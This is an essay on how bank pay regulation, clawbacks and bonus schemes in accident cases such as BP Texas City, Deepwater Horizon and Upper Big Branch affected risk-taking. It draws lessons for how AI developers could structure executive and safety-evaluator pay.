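Banking has tested pay rules as a way to curb risk on a larger scale than any other industry. Since 2010, regulators in Britain and the European Union have set rules for thousands of bankers' bonuses, covering how much must be deferred, how large the bonuses can be and when a bank can take them back. Researchers can compare these bankers with others the rules didn't cover, and many of a bank's mistakes eventually appear in its accounts. But the effects of the pay rules are harder to isolate because regulators were also making banks safer in other ways, such as by requiring them to rely less on borrowed money.

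### Whether pay caused the crisis

The case for the rules rests on the disputed claim that bankers took too much risk before 2008 because their pay rewarded it. When the American investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed that year, media reports largely assumed that their executives had lost their fortunes too. That suggested the executives had misunderstood the risks, since few people knowingly gamble away their own wealth.

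Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, found that this story was wrong. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at each firm took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman. That was more than their shares had been worth at the start of the period, so they came out ahead while their shareholders lost most of their money. In *Paid to Fail* (2010), a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the researchers argue that the story had led commentators to play down the need to reform pay. The figures don't prove that the executives gambled deliberately, but they remove the main reason for ruling it out.

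Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found little evidence across the banking industry that chief executives' incentives were to blame for banks' losses. If bad incentives had caused the losses, banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders should have done better in the crisis. They did no better, and there was some evidence that they did worse. Banks that paid their chief executives more in options, or a larger proportion of their pay in cash bonuses, did not do worse. The chief executives did not sell down their shares before or during the crisis, and there was no sign that they had hedged against a fall in the price. They lost enormous sums, which suggests that they hadn't seen the crisis coming.

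The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose an executive starts with $50 million in shares. Each year for eight years, she receives $20 million in shares and sells $15 million. If the share price stays the same until the firm collapses, her holding grows to $90 million, and she then loses all of it. A researcher who looks only at her holding will see that it grew every year and that she lost $90 million. But she has taken out $120 million in cash, so she is $70 million better off than when she started.

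Other research gives critics of bankers' pay more support. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, review several such studies. Kolasinski and Yang found that financial firms whose chief executives had more short-term incentives before the crisis held more subprime mortgages and suffered more distress. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú found that equity incentives were especially likely to lead to default at heavily indebted banks, as the theory of risk-shifting predicts. Bhagat and Bolton concluded that managers' incentives had led to excessive risk-taking, and that unforeseeable risks alone did not explain the banks' poor performance. An earlier draft, Bhagat and Bolton (2011), noted that the effort to reform pay depended on which explanation was right.

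But pay may partly have reflected a bank's existing appetite for risk. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz found that how a bank fared in the 1998 financial crisis strongly predicted how it fared in the crisis a decade later. This suggests that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk, which would influence whom they hire and how they pay.

The dispute matters for AI developers whose founders hold large stakes. A founder's stake doesn't guarantee caution, even though she has more to lose than anyone else in the company, because it can't deter her from a danger she doesn't believe in. Bank chief executives also had a great deal to lose, and that didn't protect their banks.

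To judge how much a founder has at risk, a board would also need to count what she has already sold. If she has taken $200 million out through tender offers, she would still be rich after a disaster that made her remaining shares worthless.

### Making bankers wait

Britain acted early on the Financial Stability Board's 2009 principles. Its Remuneration Code of 2010 required banks to defer part of the bonuses of material risk takers, the people whose decisions can significantly affect a bank's safety. The category goes well beyond top executives. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022), a Bank of England working paper, counts about 4,400 to 4,900 of them a year at major British banks from 2014 to 2019. Banks also had to pay at least half of each bonus in shares or similar instruments, so that its value depended on how the bank performed.

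The waiting periods rose and then fell:

| Rules from | Minimum deferral | Part of the bonus deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Three to five years, in practice usually three | At least 40%, or 60% for bonuses above £500,000 and for directors of significant firms |
| 2016 | Seven years for the most senior managers, five for some other senior staff, three for the rest | As before |
| October 2025 | Four years for everyone covered | At least 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of anything above it |

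The latest rules come from *Remuneration Reform* (2025) by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It made the change jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes a cut in deferral for senior bankers from eight years to four. The older rules set a minimum of seven years, so the eighth is probably the further period of up to a year for which bankers had to keep deferred shares after receiving them.

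Under the old rules, a senior manager with a £1 million bonus had to wait for at least £600,000 of it, and the first instalment came in the third year. She now has to wait for only £468,000, and the instalments can start after one year. If the four instalments are equal, she will have received three by the end of the third year. If the bank then discovers that she made a terrible decision, it can cancel only the remaining £117,000.

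The regulators chose four years partly because, in their own records, 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking in recent years had come to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. One respondent to their consultation had asked for a three-year minimum, arguing that most bad outcomes emerge by then. The regulators had first proposed five years for the most senior managers before settling on four. They attributed the change partly to British banks' need to compete for staff and to the rules in most other countries.

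By the regulators' figures, about three in ten bad outcomes come to light only after a four-year deferral has ended. The regulators argue that other powers cover these cases. A bank must freeze all of a person's unpaid awards while it investigates her, and it can cut bonuses from other years if it finds her at fault. As of 2022, banks could also claw back bonuses for seven years, or in some cases up to ten for the most senior managers. The 2025 policy statement still cites "enhanced clawback periods" among the safeguards.

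AI developers have no equivalent of the 70% figure. The four-year period is based on bad loans and misconduct. Instead of copying it, a developer would do better to estimate how long each kind of AI harm takes to appear, and accept that for some kinds no practical waiting period is long enough.

*Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) provides the best evidence that these rules reduced risk. It compares British banks with other British companies before and after the 2010 code. Systemic risk, the danger that one firm's troubles will spread through the financial system, rose for both groups after 2010, but it rose less for the banks. Regulators wanted this result, but the code may have slowed an increase in risk rather than made banks safer than before. British banks also faced other new rules in those years, and a comparison with non-banks can't fully separate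 their effects from the code's.

On the downside, the same research found that unforced departures of chief executives were more common at British banks than at other British companies. An earlier draft, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?* (2016), used data on 2,470 executives at 532 British companies from 2006 to 2012, and compared the banks' chief executives with those of similar European and American banks. It also found that pay contracts became more complicated. Shares in the affected British firms rose by 5% in the three days around the announcement of the code, so investors didn't seem to expect the departures or the complexity to outweigh the benefits.

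Banks also paid people more to accept the wait. Sakalauskaite and Harris studied the 2016 change, which lengthened deferral for some material risk takers at a bank but not for others, and found that total pay rose more for those who had to wait longer. Some banks had also been voluntarily deferring slightly more of the bonus than the rules required, and this extra part nearly halved for the affected staff. It averaged only about 5% of bonuses, but the cut shows how employers can weaken a rule's effect while still complying with it.

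Longer deferral may not explain all of the rise in pay. Some of the affected staff may have been promoted in 2016, and separate rules made the most senior personally accountable for parts of their bank that year. But Sakalauskaite and Harris found that pay also rose for affected staff who did not take on this accountability, which suggests that longer deferral was at least part of the reason. An AI developer that defers bonuses should expect its staff to ask for more money in return, particularly if rivals pay bonuses immediately.

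### Capping the bonus

In 2014 the European Union went further and capped material risk takers' variable pay, mostly bonuses, at 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% with shareholder approval.

Banks affected by the bonus cap responded by raising salaries. Colonnello and colleagues collected the contracts of executives at 45 large banks in 14 EU countries from 2010 to 2016, and compared executives whose contracts exceeded the 200% limit in 2013 with those whose contracts already complied. Among the executives above the limit, the maximum bonus averaged more than four times fixed pay, and for some it was about seven times. After the cap, their fixed pay rose, their maximum bonus fell, and their expected pay did not change significantly.

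Suppose an executive had a fixed salary of €1 million and a maximum bonus of €4.3 million, and usually earned 60% of the maximum, for expected pay of €3.58 million. Her bank could keep her expected pay the same by raising her salary to about €1.63 million and cutting her maximum bonus to about €3.25 million, twice the new salary. She would then gain less from an excellent year but earn 63% more in a year with no bonus.

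That change could make her more willing to take risks. Colonnello and colleagues found no sign that the affected banks became safer, and several signs that they became riskier. The cost of insuring against their default rose relative to the cost for their home governments, and their shares moved more strongly with the market. Two of three measures of systemic risk also rose, and the third did not change. Colonnello and colleagues suggest that a higher salary works like insurance, because an executive with a secure income loses less if a risk goes wrong. With less to gain from a bonus, she may also put less effort into managing risk.

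Only 24 executives at nine banks had contracts above the limit, so a few unusual banks could have influenced these results. The published version, *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023), calls its evidence on risk "only suggestive" and claims only that the cap did not reduce risk-taking, which is the safer conclusion to rely on.

Banks had warned that the cap would drive away their best people. More executives did leave after it took effect, but the increase came from chief executives at poorly performing banks, which suggests that boards had dismissed them. Colonnello and colleagues traced about three-quarters of the 101 executives who left, and only 27% of those traced became executives at another company, so few seem to have left for a better job. Boards may have had to rely on dismissal to punish poor results because more of a chief executive's pay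 was guaranteed.

Banks kept replacing bonuses with fixed pay. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that when a material risk taker's bonus came close to the 200% limit, her fixed pay grew about 5% more over the next year than that of comparable colleagues, while her total pay didn't change significantly. The banks mostly raised "role-based allowances", fixed payments tied to a job, which they could adjust more easily than a salary when someone changed jobs. Only about 4% of those studied were close to the limit, so the effect on the banks' costs was small.

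The cap also weakened the other rules by moving pay from bonuses into salaries and allowances. A bank can defer a bonus, pay it in shares and take it back, but it pays salaries and allowances in cash and can't recover them. Raising AI executives' salaries to reduce their incentives could cause the same problem. For risk evaluators, replacing bonuses with salary may be an advantage, because the aim is to leave them with nothing to gain from a release.

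### Lifting the cap

Britain removed the bonus cap on 31 October 2023, after leaving the EU, while EU banks remained subject to it. This allowed a second test, this time of removing the cap. *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by David De Angelis, Hitesh Doshi and two colleagues at the University of Houston, compares British and EU banks before and after the change. British banks did not become significantly more likely to default or to suffer extreme losses, but their shares moved more strongly with the market, and they borrowed more relative to their own funds.

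Market-linked risk therefore seems to have risen both after the EU imposed the cap and after Britain removed it. Both changes could have raised risk, if introducing the cap gave executives insurance and removing it gave them a reason to take risks. But it is at least as likely that one or both comparisons picked up something else that was happening to the banks. Neither result is strong enough to show that a bonus cap controls risk.

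The effects on pay were much clearer. In 2024 the total pay of top managers at British banks rose by about 17% relative to EU banks, or $2.43 million each, almost all of it in variable pay. Fixed pay, which banks had raised to get around the cap, stayed the same after the cap ended. The *October 2025 UK Bankers Remuneration Rules Update* (2025) from ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, reports that the large listed British banks proposed much higher proportions of variable pay in 2025. Regulators hope this will eventually reduce fixed pay.

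De Angelis and colleagues found that removing the bonus cap didn't raise the value of British banks, as it should have if the cap had been making it hard for them to recruit. They suggest that the banks began bidding against each other for the same people, which cancelled out any gain from the freedom to design their own pay. If so, a limit that applies to every competitor saves them all money, even though each would exceed it if it could.

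One of the main objections to making pay more cautious at AI developers is the fear that rivals will hire away staff. A rule that bound every developer would remove much of that fear, at least within one country. A single board can't do this, and developers that agreed privately to limit pay might break competition law.

The research also suggests that firms' pay habits survive regulation. After the cap ended, the banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013 increased them almost three times as much as the banks that had relied on them least, even though the cap had been in force for almost a decade. An AI developer used to giving large rewards for fast launches might similarly resume them as soon as a rule or a worried board stopped preventing it.

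### The American rule and Silicon Valley Bank

The United States has had a law on bankers' pay since 2010 but has never put it into effect. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, requires six agencies to jointly write rules for financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. One of the six is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016), the rules must ban incentive pay arrangements that encourage inappropriate risks, either because the pay is excessive or because it could lead to a material financial loss. They must also require institutions to disclose information about their incentive pay.

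Congress gave the agencies nine months to write the rule, according to bankregblog's *The Third Attempt at Section 956*. They published a first proposal in April 2011, as the nine months ran out, and a second in 2016. In May 2024, banking and housing regulators reintroduced the 2016 version, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them. Martin Gruenberg, then chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said the proposal would not advance unless all the required agencies signed on, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). By September 2025, regulators had moved the proposal from their short-term agenda to their long-term one, according to *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), a post on an executive pay blog whose headline called the rule dead "for now".

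Such a rule might have addressed the pay incentives at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value and depositors rushed to withdraw. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that senior managers' pay through 2022 had depended on short-term earnings and equity returns and had included no measure of risk. It concluded that this gave managers a financial reason to put short-term profit ahead of sound risk management.

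The review can't show that a better bonus plan would have saved the bank. It also blamed the bank's directors for failing to oversee management and the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for acting slowly on problems they knew about. Another finding gives reason to doubt that tying bonuses to measured risk would have helped. When the bank's models showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the models' assumptions to make the risk look smaller instead of dealing with it. If their bonuses had depended on those models, they would have had one more reason to do so.

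An AI developer that based bonuses on its own estimate of a model's danger would face the same problem, since the people whose bonuses depended on the estimate could influence the tests, thresholds and assumptions behind it. A risk measure in a bonus plan is only useful if people who aren't paid under the plan control it.

### What American clawback law covers

The SEC adopted Rule 10D-1 in October 2022 to carry out another part of the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule directs the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require a clawback policy from the companies they list. *Framework of Dodd-Frank Act "Clawback" Policy (Finally) Coming into Focus*, a summary by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the policy covers incentive pay awarded by mistake because a company's accounts were wrong. A company that has to restate its accounts must recover the excess from its current and former executives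 for the three previous years, whether or not they did anything wrong.

Suppose a chief executive's bonus is 1% of profit. The company reports a profit of $100 million and pays her $1 million, then discovers an error and restates the profit as $80 million. She should have received $800,000, so she must return $200,000, even if an accountant made the error.

The rule doesn't cover safety failures. If the company had earned its $100 million by releasing a dangerous product, and paid $500 million in compensation for the harm two years later, its earlier accounts could still have been correct when published. The compensation would reduce profit in the year the company recognised the cost, and the chief executive could keep her whole earlier bonus. The rule also applies only to listed companies, so a privately held AI developer doesn't have to adopt any clawback. Either kind of company can voluntarily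 adopt a broader policy.

Research on clawbacks that companies adopted voluntarily, before the rule, suggests that executives adapt to what a clawback covers. Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen, Tai-Yuan Chen and Yangxin Yu found in a 2012 article that companies had fewer accounting restatements after adopting one. In a 2015 article, they found that managers relied less on accounting judgements to raise reported earnings, such as optimistic estimates of how many customers would pay, but turned more to changes in the business itself. For example, a manager can raise this year's profit by cutting research or by offering discounts to bring forward next year's sales. These decisions are legal and don't lead to a restatement, so the clawback doesn't cover them. They may also harm the company more than an optimistic estimate would.

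The total amount of earnings management did not fall. Companies chose whether to adopt these clawbacks, so other differences between adopters and non-adopters may explain part of the result. But the result is what Goodhart's law predicts when people have money at stake. If an AI developer's clawback applied only to, say, a documented breach of its safety framework, managers might write a vaguer framework or keep fewer documents.

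It is less clear whether clawbacks make companies take fewer risks overall. John Thanassoulis and Misa Tanaka modelled a bank that the government would rescue if it failed, and found that clawback rules reduced excessive risk-taking if regulators also limited how steeply pay rose with performance. Without that limit, shareholders could offset the clawback by making pay rise more steeply. This agrees with the laboratory tests, in which a high target weakened the effect of malus.

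### Why boards seldom take pay back

Companies rarely make large public recoveries of pay for misconduct, as opposed to accounting errors. The usual example is Wells Fargo, which recovered tens of millions of dollars from two former executives after its staff opened accounts without customers' consent. Boards have several reasons to avoid pursuing such recoveries.

The first difficulty with clawbacks for misconduct is proof. After a financial restatement, the board can calculate how much pay to recover, but for misconduct it must show who knew what. Suppose an AI model causes harm 18 months after its release. An evaluator had flagged a related problem, her manager had judged it minor, an executive had approved the release on the manager's advice, and an engineer had later changed the safeguards. Each can blame another, and the company's lawyers may doubt that a court would hold any one of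 them responsible.

British regulators have tried to deal with this by requiring banks to consider cutting pay up the management chain after a bad outcome, not just for the person closest to it. During the 2025 consultation, several banks complained that they didn't know what counted as a "reasonable" adjustment, or what to do when outside events such as a market shock had contributed. The regulators refused to give more guidance, saying that banks' businesses differ too much. Banks therefore have to rely on their own judgement, which makes them reluctant to act.

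A bonus that has been paid may also be hard to recover. An executive who received $1 million might have paid $450,000 in tax and spent much of the rest on a house. If the board demands the full sum, she has to raise the money elsewhere and then try to get the tax back. That gives her a strong reason to fight in court, and the company may spend more on lawyers than it could recover.

Admitting fault can cost a developer even more. If it takes back an executive's bonus because she released a model recklessly, people harmed by the model will cite the decision when they sue. If the board approved the release, it may also be admitting its own mistake. Directors might prefer to let the executive resign quietly, especially if they appointed her and expect to work with her friends for years.

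Malus avoids some of these problems, because the executive, not the company, has to sue. The British rule also freezes awards during an investigation, so a bank doesn't have to pay an instalment that falls due before the investigation ends and then claw it back. A developer could write the same provision into its deferral plan.

Deferred pay can become a weaker deterrent when someone changes jobs. A new employer often compensates a recruit for the deferred pay she gives up by leaving, which is known as a buy-out. If she made a reckless decision at her old firm, she can escape malus by accepting an offer before anyone finds out, and the new employer bears the cost. Britain has rules on buy-outs for this reason, though the 2025 reforms exempted smaller firms. No such rules apply to AI developers, which compete fiercely for a small number of experienced people. If a developer cancelled the deferred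 pay of an engineer who left before a problem came to light, a rival might already have replaced it with its own shares.

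## What accident investigations found about bonuses

Comparisons between banks show what happened on average but seldom why. Accident investigators can get closer to the reasons because they read managers' emails, interview staff and obtain bonus formulas. But they can't show how often bonuses contribute to accidents, because they don't investigate sites where no accident happened, including any where a bonus plan prevented one.

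### Low injury rates at a dangerous refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 180. Staff were restarting a processing unit with three pieces of essential equipment that managers knew were faulty but nobody had repaired, including the device that measured how full a tower was.

In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told the head of the company's refining and marketing business that they had achieved a "best ever" rate of recordable injuries, the measure BP watched most closely. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that leaks and other unplanned releases had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In March 2004 a pipe ruptured and caused a $30 million fire, and three workers died in two other accidents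 later that year.

Leaks are a better guide to process safety than injury rates, because any leak might have become an explosion. There were hundreds of leaks a year, enough for a board to see a trend without waiting for a disaster. BP counted the leaks but did not use the counts to manage the refinery. Workers told consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophes.

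The refinery's bonus formula included a measure of process safety, the share of follow-up tasks from audits and similar reviews that staff had completed, until BP removed it in 2003. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. This is the most direct sign in the investigation that pay affected process safety, but the evidence is weak because the refinery was also under pressure to cut costs in those years. The consultants also warned of a "check the box" mentality, so staff may have reached 95% partly by marking tasks complete without properly doing them.

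BP's managers raised the site's bonus scores despite the three deaths in 2004. In March 2005, less than a week before the explosion, the head of the refinery thanked supervisors for safety efforts that had led a senior executive to increase the scores "and improve all of our payouts!"

The injury rate also misled people further up the company. BP's head of refining safety said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injuries were falling. A poor safety measure can therefore do harm even if nobody changes their behavior to earn the bonus, because directors rely on it to decide where to look.

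Managers had little reason to worry about slow deterioration. The consultants reported that personal safety counted for or against managers "on their current watch", while the consequences of skipping maintenance might come "on someone else's watch". The consultants had never seen so many leadership changes at one site in such a short time. This is a good argument for deferring bonuses, because a manager who moved on after two years would still have had something to lose if a neglected pipe burst in the third.

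Incentives also seem to have discouraged people from reporting problems. BP's investigators concluded after the 2004 fire that incentives at the refinery "may encourage hiding mistakes". A business plan dated 15 March 2005 warned that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences" and would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Eight earlier incidents had involved the same vent system as the explosion, and BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

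Better bonuses for the refinery's managers might not have been enough, because they did not control the budget. In late 2004 BP's refining leaders asked for a 25% cut in the next year's budget. The head of the refinery argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored. An AI developer could have a similar problem if it paid its risk evaluators well for careful work but gave them a week to do a month's worth of testing on a model.

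At the Board's urging, BP set up and paid for a separate review of its five American refineries, led by the former secretary of state James Baker. According to the journalist Izundu, *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. The panel found serious deficiencies at all five refineries, so the problem went beyond one badly run site.

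According to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007), the panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money, but the Board blamed "drastic cost-cutting". If the Board was right, budget cuts probably contributed more to the explosion than the bonus formula did.

The panel recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's directors for five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, improve its incident reporting and use new safety indicators. These changes would give a compensation committee safety information that didn't come only from the managers whose pay it sets.

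Texas City was one of several sites with good injury records before a disaster. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) lists others, including a Phillips chemical plant in Texas where 23 workers died in 1989 after several million working hours without an injury that kept anyone from their normal duties. These cases show that a low injury rate doesn't rule out a major accident, but they don't show that low rates make explosions more likely. If injuries and explosions were unrelated and 90% of plants had low injury rates, about 90% of explosions would happen at those plants.

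### Transocean's "best year in safety"

Five years after Texas City, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The Board found that both companies measured and rewarded personal safety and had low injury rates, but gave less attention to process safety. BP's drilling business had much the same weakness that investigators had found in its refineries.

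Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), an amended annual report, explains how the company calculated its executives' bonuses for 2010. Safety had a weight of 25%, split equally between two fleet-wide rates. One was the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. The other was based on how serious each incident could have been, scored from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a potential death.

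The potential severity rate was sensible because it counted near misses as well as injuries. A heavy tool that fell from a height and missed everyone could score as many points as a death. But the managers responsible for a rig assigned the points for its incidents themselves, though the company reviewed their decisions.

The injury rate for 2010 was 0.74, slightly worse than the target of 0.73, so that part of the bonus paid 95.2% of its target amount. The potential severity rate was 35.4, better than the target of 38.0, so that part paid 134.8%. The combined safety score was 115% in a year when nine employees died.

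The nine deaths had little effect on bonuses because the formula spread them over 40.4 million hours of work. Transocean's injury rate implies about 150 recordable cases that year, and without the deaths the rate would have been about 0.70. If each death scored 30 points for severity, the nine made up 270 of the fleet's 7,133 points. On the plan's payment scales, the deaths cut bonuses by about 6% of target, or roughly $50,000 for the chief executive, Steven Newman, whose target bonus was $900,000.

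Transocean's compensation committee could override the formula, and had done so in each of the two previous years:

| Year | Employees killed | The committee's decision | Bonus paid, as a share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2 | Cancelled the safety part | 87.4% on average |
| 2009 | 4 | Cancelled the whole bonus | 0% |
| 2010 | 9 | Cancelled half of the safety part | 44.8% |

In 2010 Newman recommended cancelling the payment for the injury rate, and the committee agreed but kept the payment for potential severity. Transocean said it had cancelled the 2009 bonus because employees had died in four regions within a short time. It gave no similar reason for the milder decision in 2010. The directors may have seen the blowout as a single event for which BP shared the blame, or they may have feared that a harsher decision would look like an admission of fault in court.

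Executives can't easily predict decisions like these. A manager who watched the committee cancel the whole bonus after four deaths, and then pay almost half of it after nine, would not know what to expect after the next accident. If the plan had included a gate that cancelled the bonus after any death, the committee could not have chosen how much to pay.

Transocean's April 2011 proxy statement claimed an "exemplary statistical safety record" and the company's best year ever for safety. The company soon conceded that this "may have been insensitive", according to Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011), which put the top five executives' bonuses at $898,282 in total. The executives then said they would donate the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

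The SEC also challenged the claim, asking Transocean to explain how it calculated the two rates and why it had paid safety bonuses for 2010 after withholding them in earlier years (Transocean, 2011). Transocean added the details in its amended report and disclosed that its published potential severity rate for 2008 was 34.0, better than the 2010 figure. It had since changed its method, and under the new one the 2008 rate would have been 43.5. Without that explanation, outsiders couldn't have checked whether 2010 was the best year.

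More of the 2010 bonus came from a computer system than from safety. The measures for cash flow and for the cost of new rigs, which together made up 60% of the plan, paid nothing. The launch of a new business software system contributed about 28 of the 44.8 percentage points, and safety contributed about 17. (Transocean gives a payout of 173% for the software measure, but its own scales produce 187%, which is the figure that fits the total.)

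*Rig owner in Gulf oil spill gives executives big bonuses* (Ghana Business News, 2011) reports that the committee's cut cost Newman roughly $100,000, leaving him a bonus of $374,062. In February 2011 his salary rose by $200,000 a year. In November 2010, seven months after the blowout, Transocean had granted three other executives share awards worth $2 million in total to stop them from leaving. An AI developer's board would face the same pressure to retain executives after an accident, because the people it wanted to penalise might be the ones it most needed to repair the damage.

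The executives lost more on their equity than on their bonuses. In February 2010 they had received options to buy shares at $83.32, and by the end of June the shares were trading at $46.33. A set of earlier performance awards also paid nothing. But the target value of Newman's new long-term awards rose from $5.4 million to $6.6 million in 2011. These included options priced at the market value on the grant date, so he would profit if the shares recovered to their level before the accident.

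The Board proposed that a company could measure process safety on a drilling rig by tracking how quickly crews respond to "kicks", which are unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well. Crews who notice a kick quickly can stop it from becoming a blowout. Transocean already had relevant data, having recorded that crews in 2009 detected 84% of kicks before 20 barrels had entered the well.

Neither company made good use of such information. On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, the Deepwater Horizon's crew responded slowly to another kick. BP never entered it in its official reporting system, and the manager of BP's well team later said he hadn't known he was required to. Transocean's report attributed the kick to abnormal pressure and listed no corrective actions. If bonuses had depended on response times, managers might have studied the incident more closely, but they might also have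 left more kicks out of the records.

Transocean did not cooperate with the Board's investigation, and the Justice Department sued to make it comply with subpoenas. When the Board presented its criticisms in 2012, the company replied that it was "gratified" by the recognition of its commitment to personal safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

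### Pay for production at Massey Energy

Fifteen days before the Macondo blowout, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, promoted its low rate of injuries that kept miners off work. Chief executive Don Blankenship's bonus depended partly on how much coal the company produced.

West Virginia's governor appointed an independent panel led by Davitt McAteer, a former head of federal mine safety. McAteer (2011), in *Upper Big Branch*, called the explosion "a failure of basic coal mine safety practices". The panel blamed a corporate mentality that put "the drive to produce coal above worker safety" (KUNC, *Report Blasts Massey for Deviance in Safety Culture*, 2011). It also found that Massey had frequently and knowingly broken the law while persuading the public that it exceeded industry safety standards. Massey disputed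 the findings (Occupational Health & Safety, *Massey Disputes Critical State Report*, 2011).

Federal investigators separately reached a similar conclusion that December. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, they issued 369 citations and orders, including 21 for "flagrant" violations, the most serious category. In 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he received a one-year prison sentence.

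These findings concern Massey's whole culture, so they can't show how much of the damage Blankenship's bonus caused. A chief executive who owned many shares would have wanted to produce more coal even without the bonus. But the case shows that a company can use a flattering safety figure to justify bonuses and to defend itself to the public. An AI developer might do the same by publicising how many safety tests its models had passed, especially if outsiders couldn't see which tests it had run.

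### Falsified injury records

Walter Cardin was the safety manager for Stone & Webster (later the Shaw Group), a contractor at three nuclear sites belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The Authority offered the contractor bonuses for meeting performance goals, one of which depended on injury rates. Between 2004 and 2006, Cardin misrecorded more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, and his employer collected over $2.5 million in safety bonuses.

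Some workers testified that the fraud had denied them proper treatment or delayed it. Cardin told the court that he hadn't known the bonuses depended on his records, but investigators had found emails in his desk about the link. A jury convicted him in November 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013).

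Investigators spent six years on the case and reviewed more than 500,000 documents. In a civil settlement, the company repaid twice the value of the bonuses, about $6.2 million according to World Nuclear News' *Jail sentence for falsification*. A company that has to repay double loses money on average only if investigators catch it more than half the time. The prison sentence was probably a stronger deterrent, but it was given to the safety manager, while the bonuses had gone to his employer.

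The case is extreme, but other schemes share the weakness that made it possible. Someone has to decide whether an event counts as an injury, how serious it was and whether it happened at work, and that person usually works for the company that gains from a low injury count. At an AI developer, someone would have to decide whether a model's strange behavior was an incident or a harmless quirk. An employee could misclassify it without making up any facts, so fraud would be far harder to prove than when a broken bone is left out of an injury log.

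In November 2012, a senior OSHA official said the agency had asked employers who objected to its policy on bonuses for low injury rates for evidence that the bonuses improved safety. None had supplied any, according to SHRM's *OSHA Policy on Safety Incentives Makes Waves*. By then, dozens of companies had dropped their schemes to stay in a federal programme for exemplary workplaces, and one that refused had lost its place.

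### Boards that cut pay after harm

Some boards have cut executive pay more than Transocean's did. In November 2015, a mine-waste dam collapsed at a mine run by Samarco, a Brazilian joint venture of the mining companies BHP and Vale, and killed 19 people. BHP paid its chief executive, Andrew Mackenzie, no bonus for that financial year. In January 2019, another dam, owned by Vale alone, collapsed at Brumadinho and killed about 270 people. Vale's board suspended executives' variable pay within days, and the chief executive stepped down that March.

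In May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to expand an iron ore mine. The site was sacred to its traditional owners and had evidence of human use going back 46,000 years. In August the board cut three executives' bonuses by about £3.8 million in total, including £2.7 million for the chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques. Investors and Aboriginal groups objected that this was too little, and in September the company announced that all three would leave.

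Jacques's reported pay for 2020 still rose by about 20%, to £7.2 million, mainly because share awards from earlier years had gained in value. In May 2021 about 61% of the votes cast opposed Rio Tinto's pay report, a rare defeat, although the vote was only advisory. The company's cut looked small next to the equity that vested in the same year, even though it was large compared with a single year's bonus. A board that wants a penalty to noticeably reduce an executive's pay would therefore need the power to cancel share awards as well as bonuses, and would need to use that power before the awards vest.

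These boards acted after visible disasters that nobody could attribute to another company's product. They would find it harder to act if an AI model had contributed to a harm alongside a careless customer and a criminal. In the mining cases, boards also decided the penalties after the event, so executives could not have known beforehand how much they would lose.

### California's legal requirement

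California has gone further by making safety-linked pay a condition of legal protection for its electricity companies. Power lines owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and the company went bankrupt the following January. The state responded with a law, AB 1054, which took effect in July 2019.

Under California's AB 1054, a utility can get a yearly safety certificate only if a regulator approves the structure of its executives' pay. If a certified utility's equipment causes a wildfire and the company asks to recover the costs, the state's utilities commission presumes that it acted reasonably. This can be worth a great deal to shareholders, because otherwise the company may have to bear those costs.

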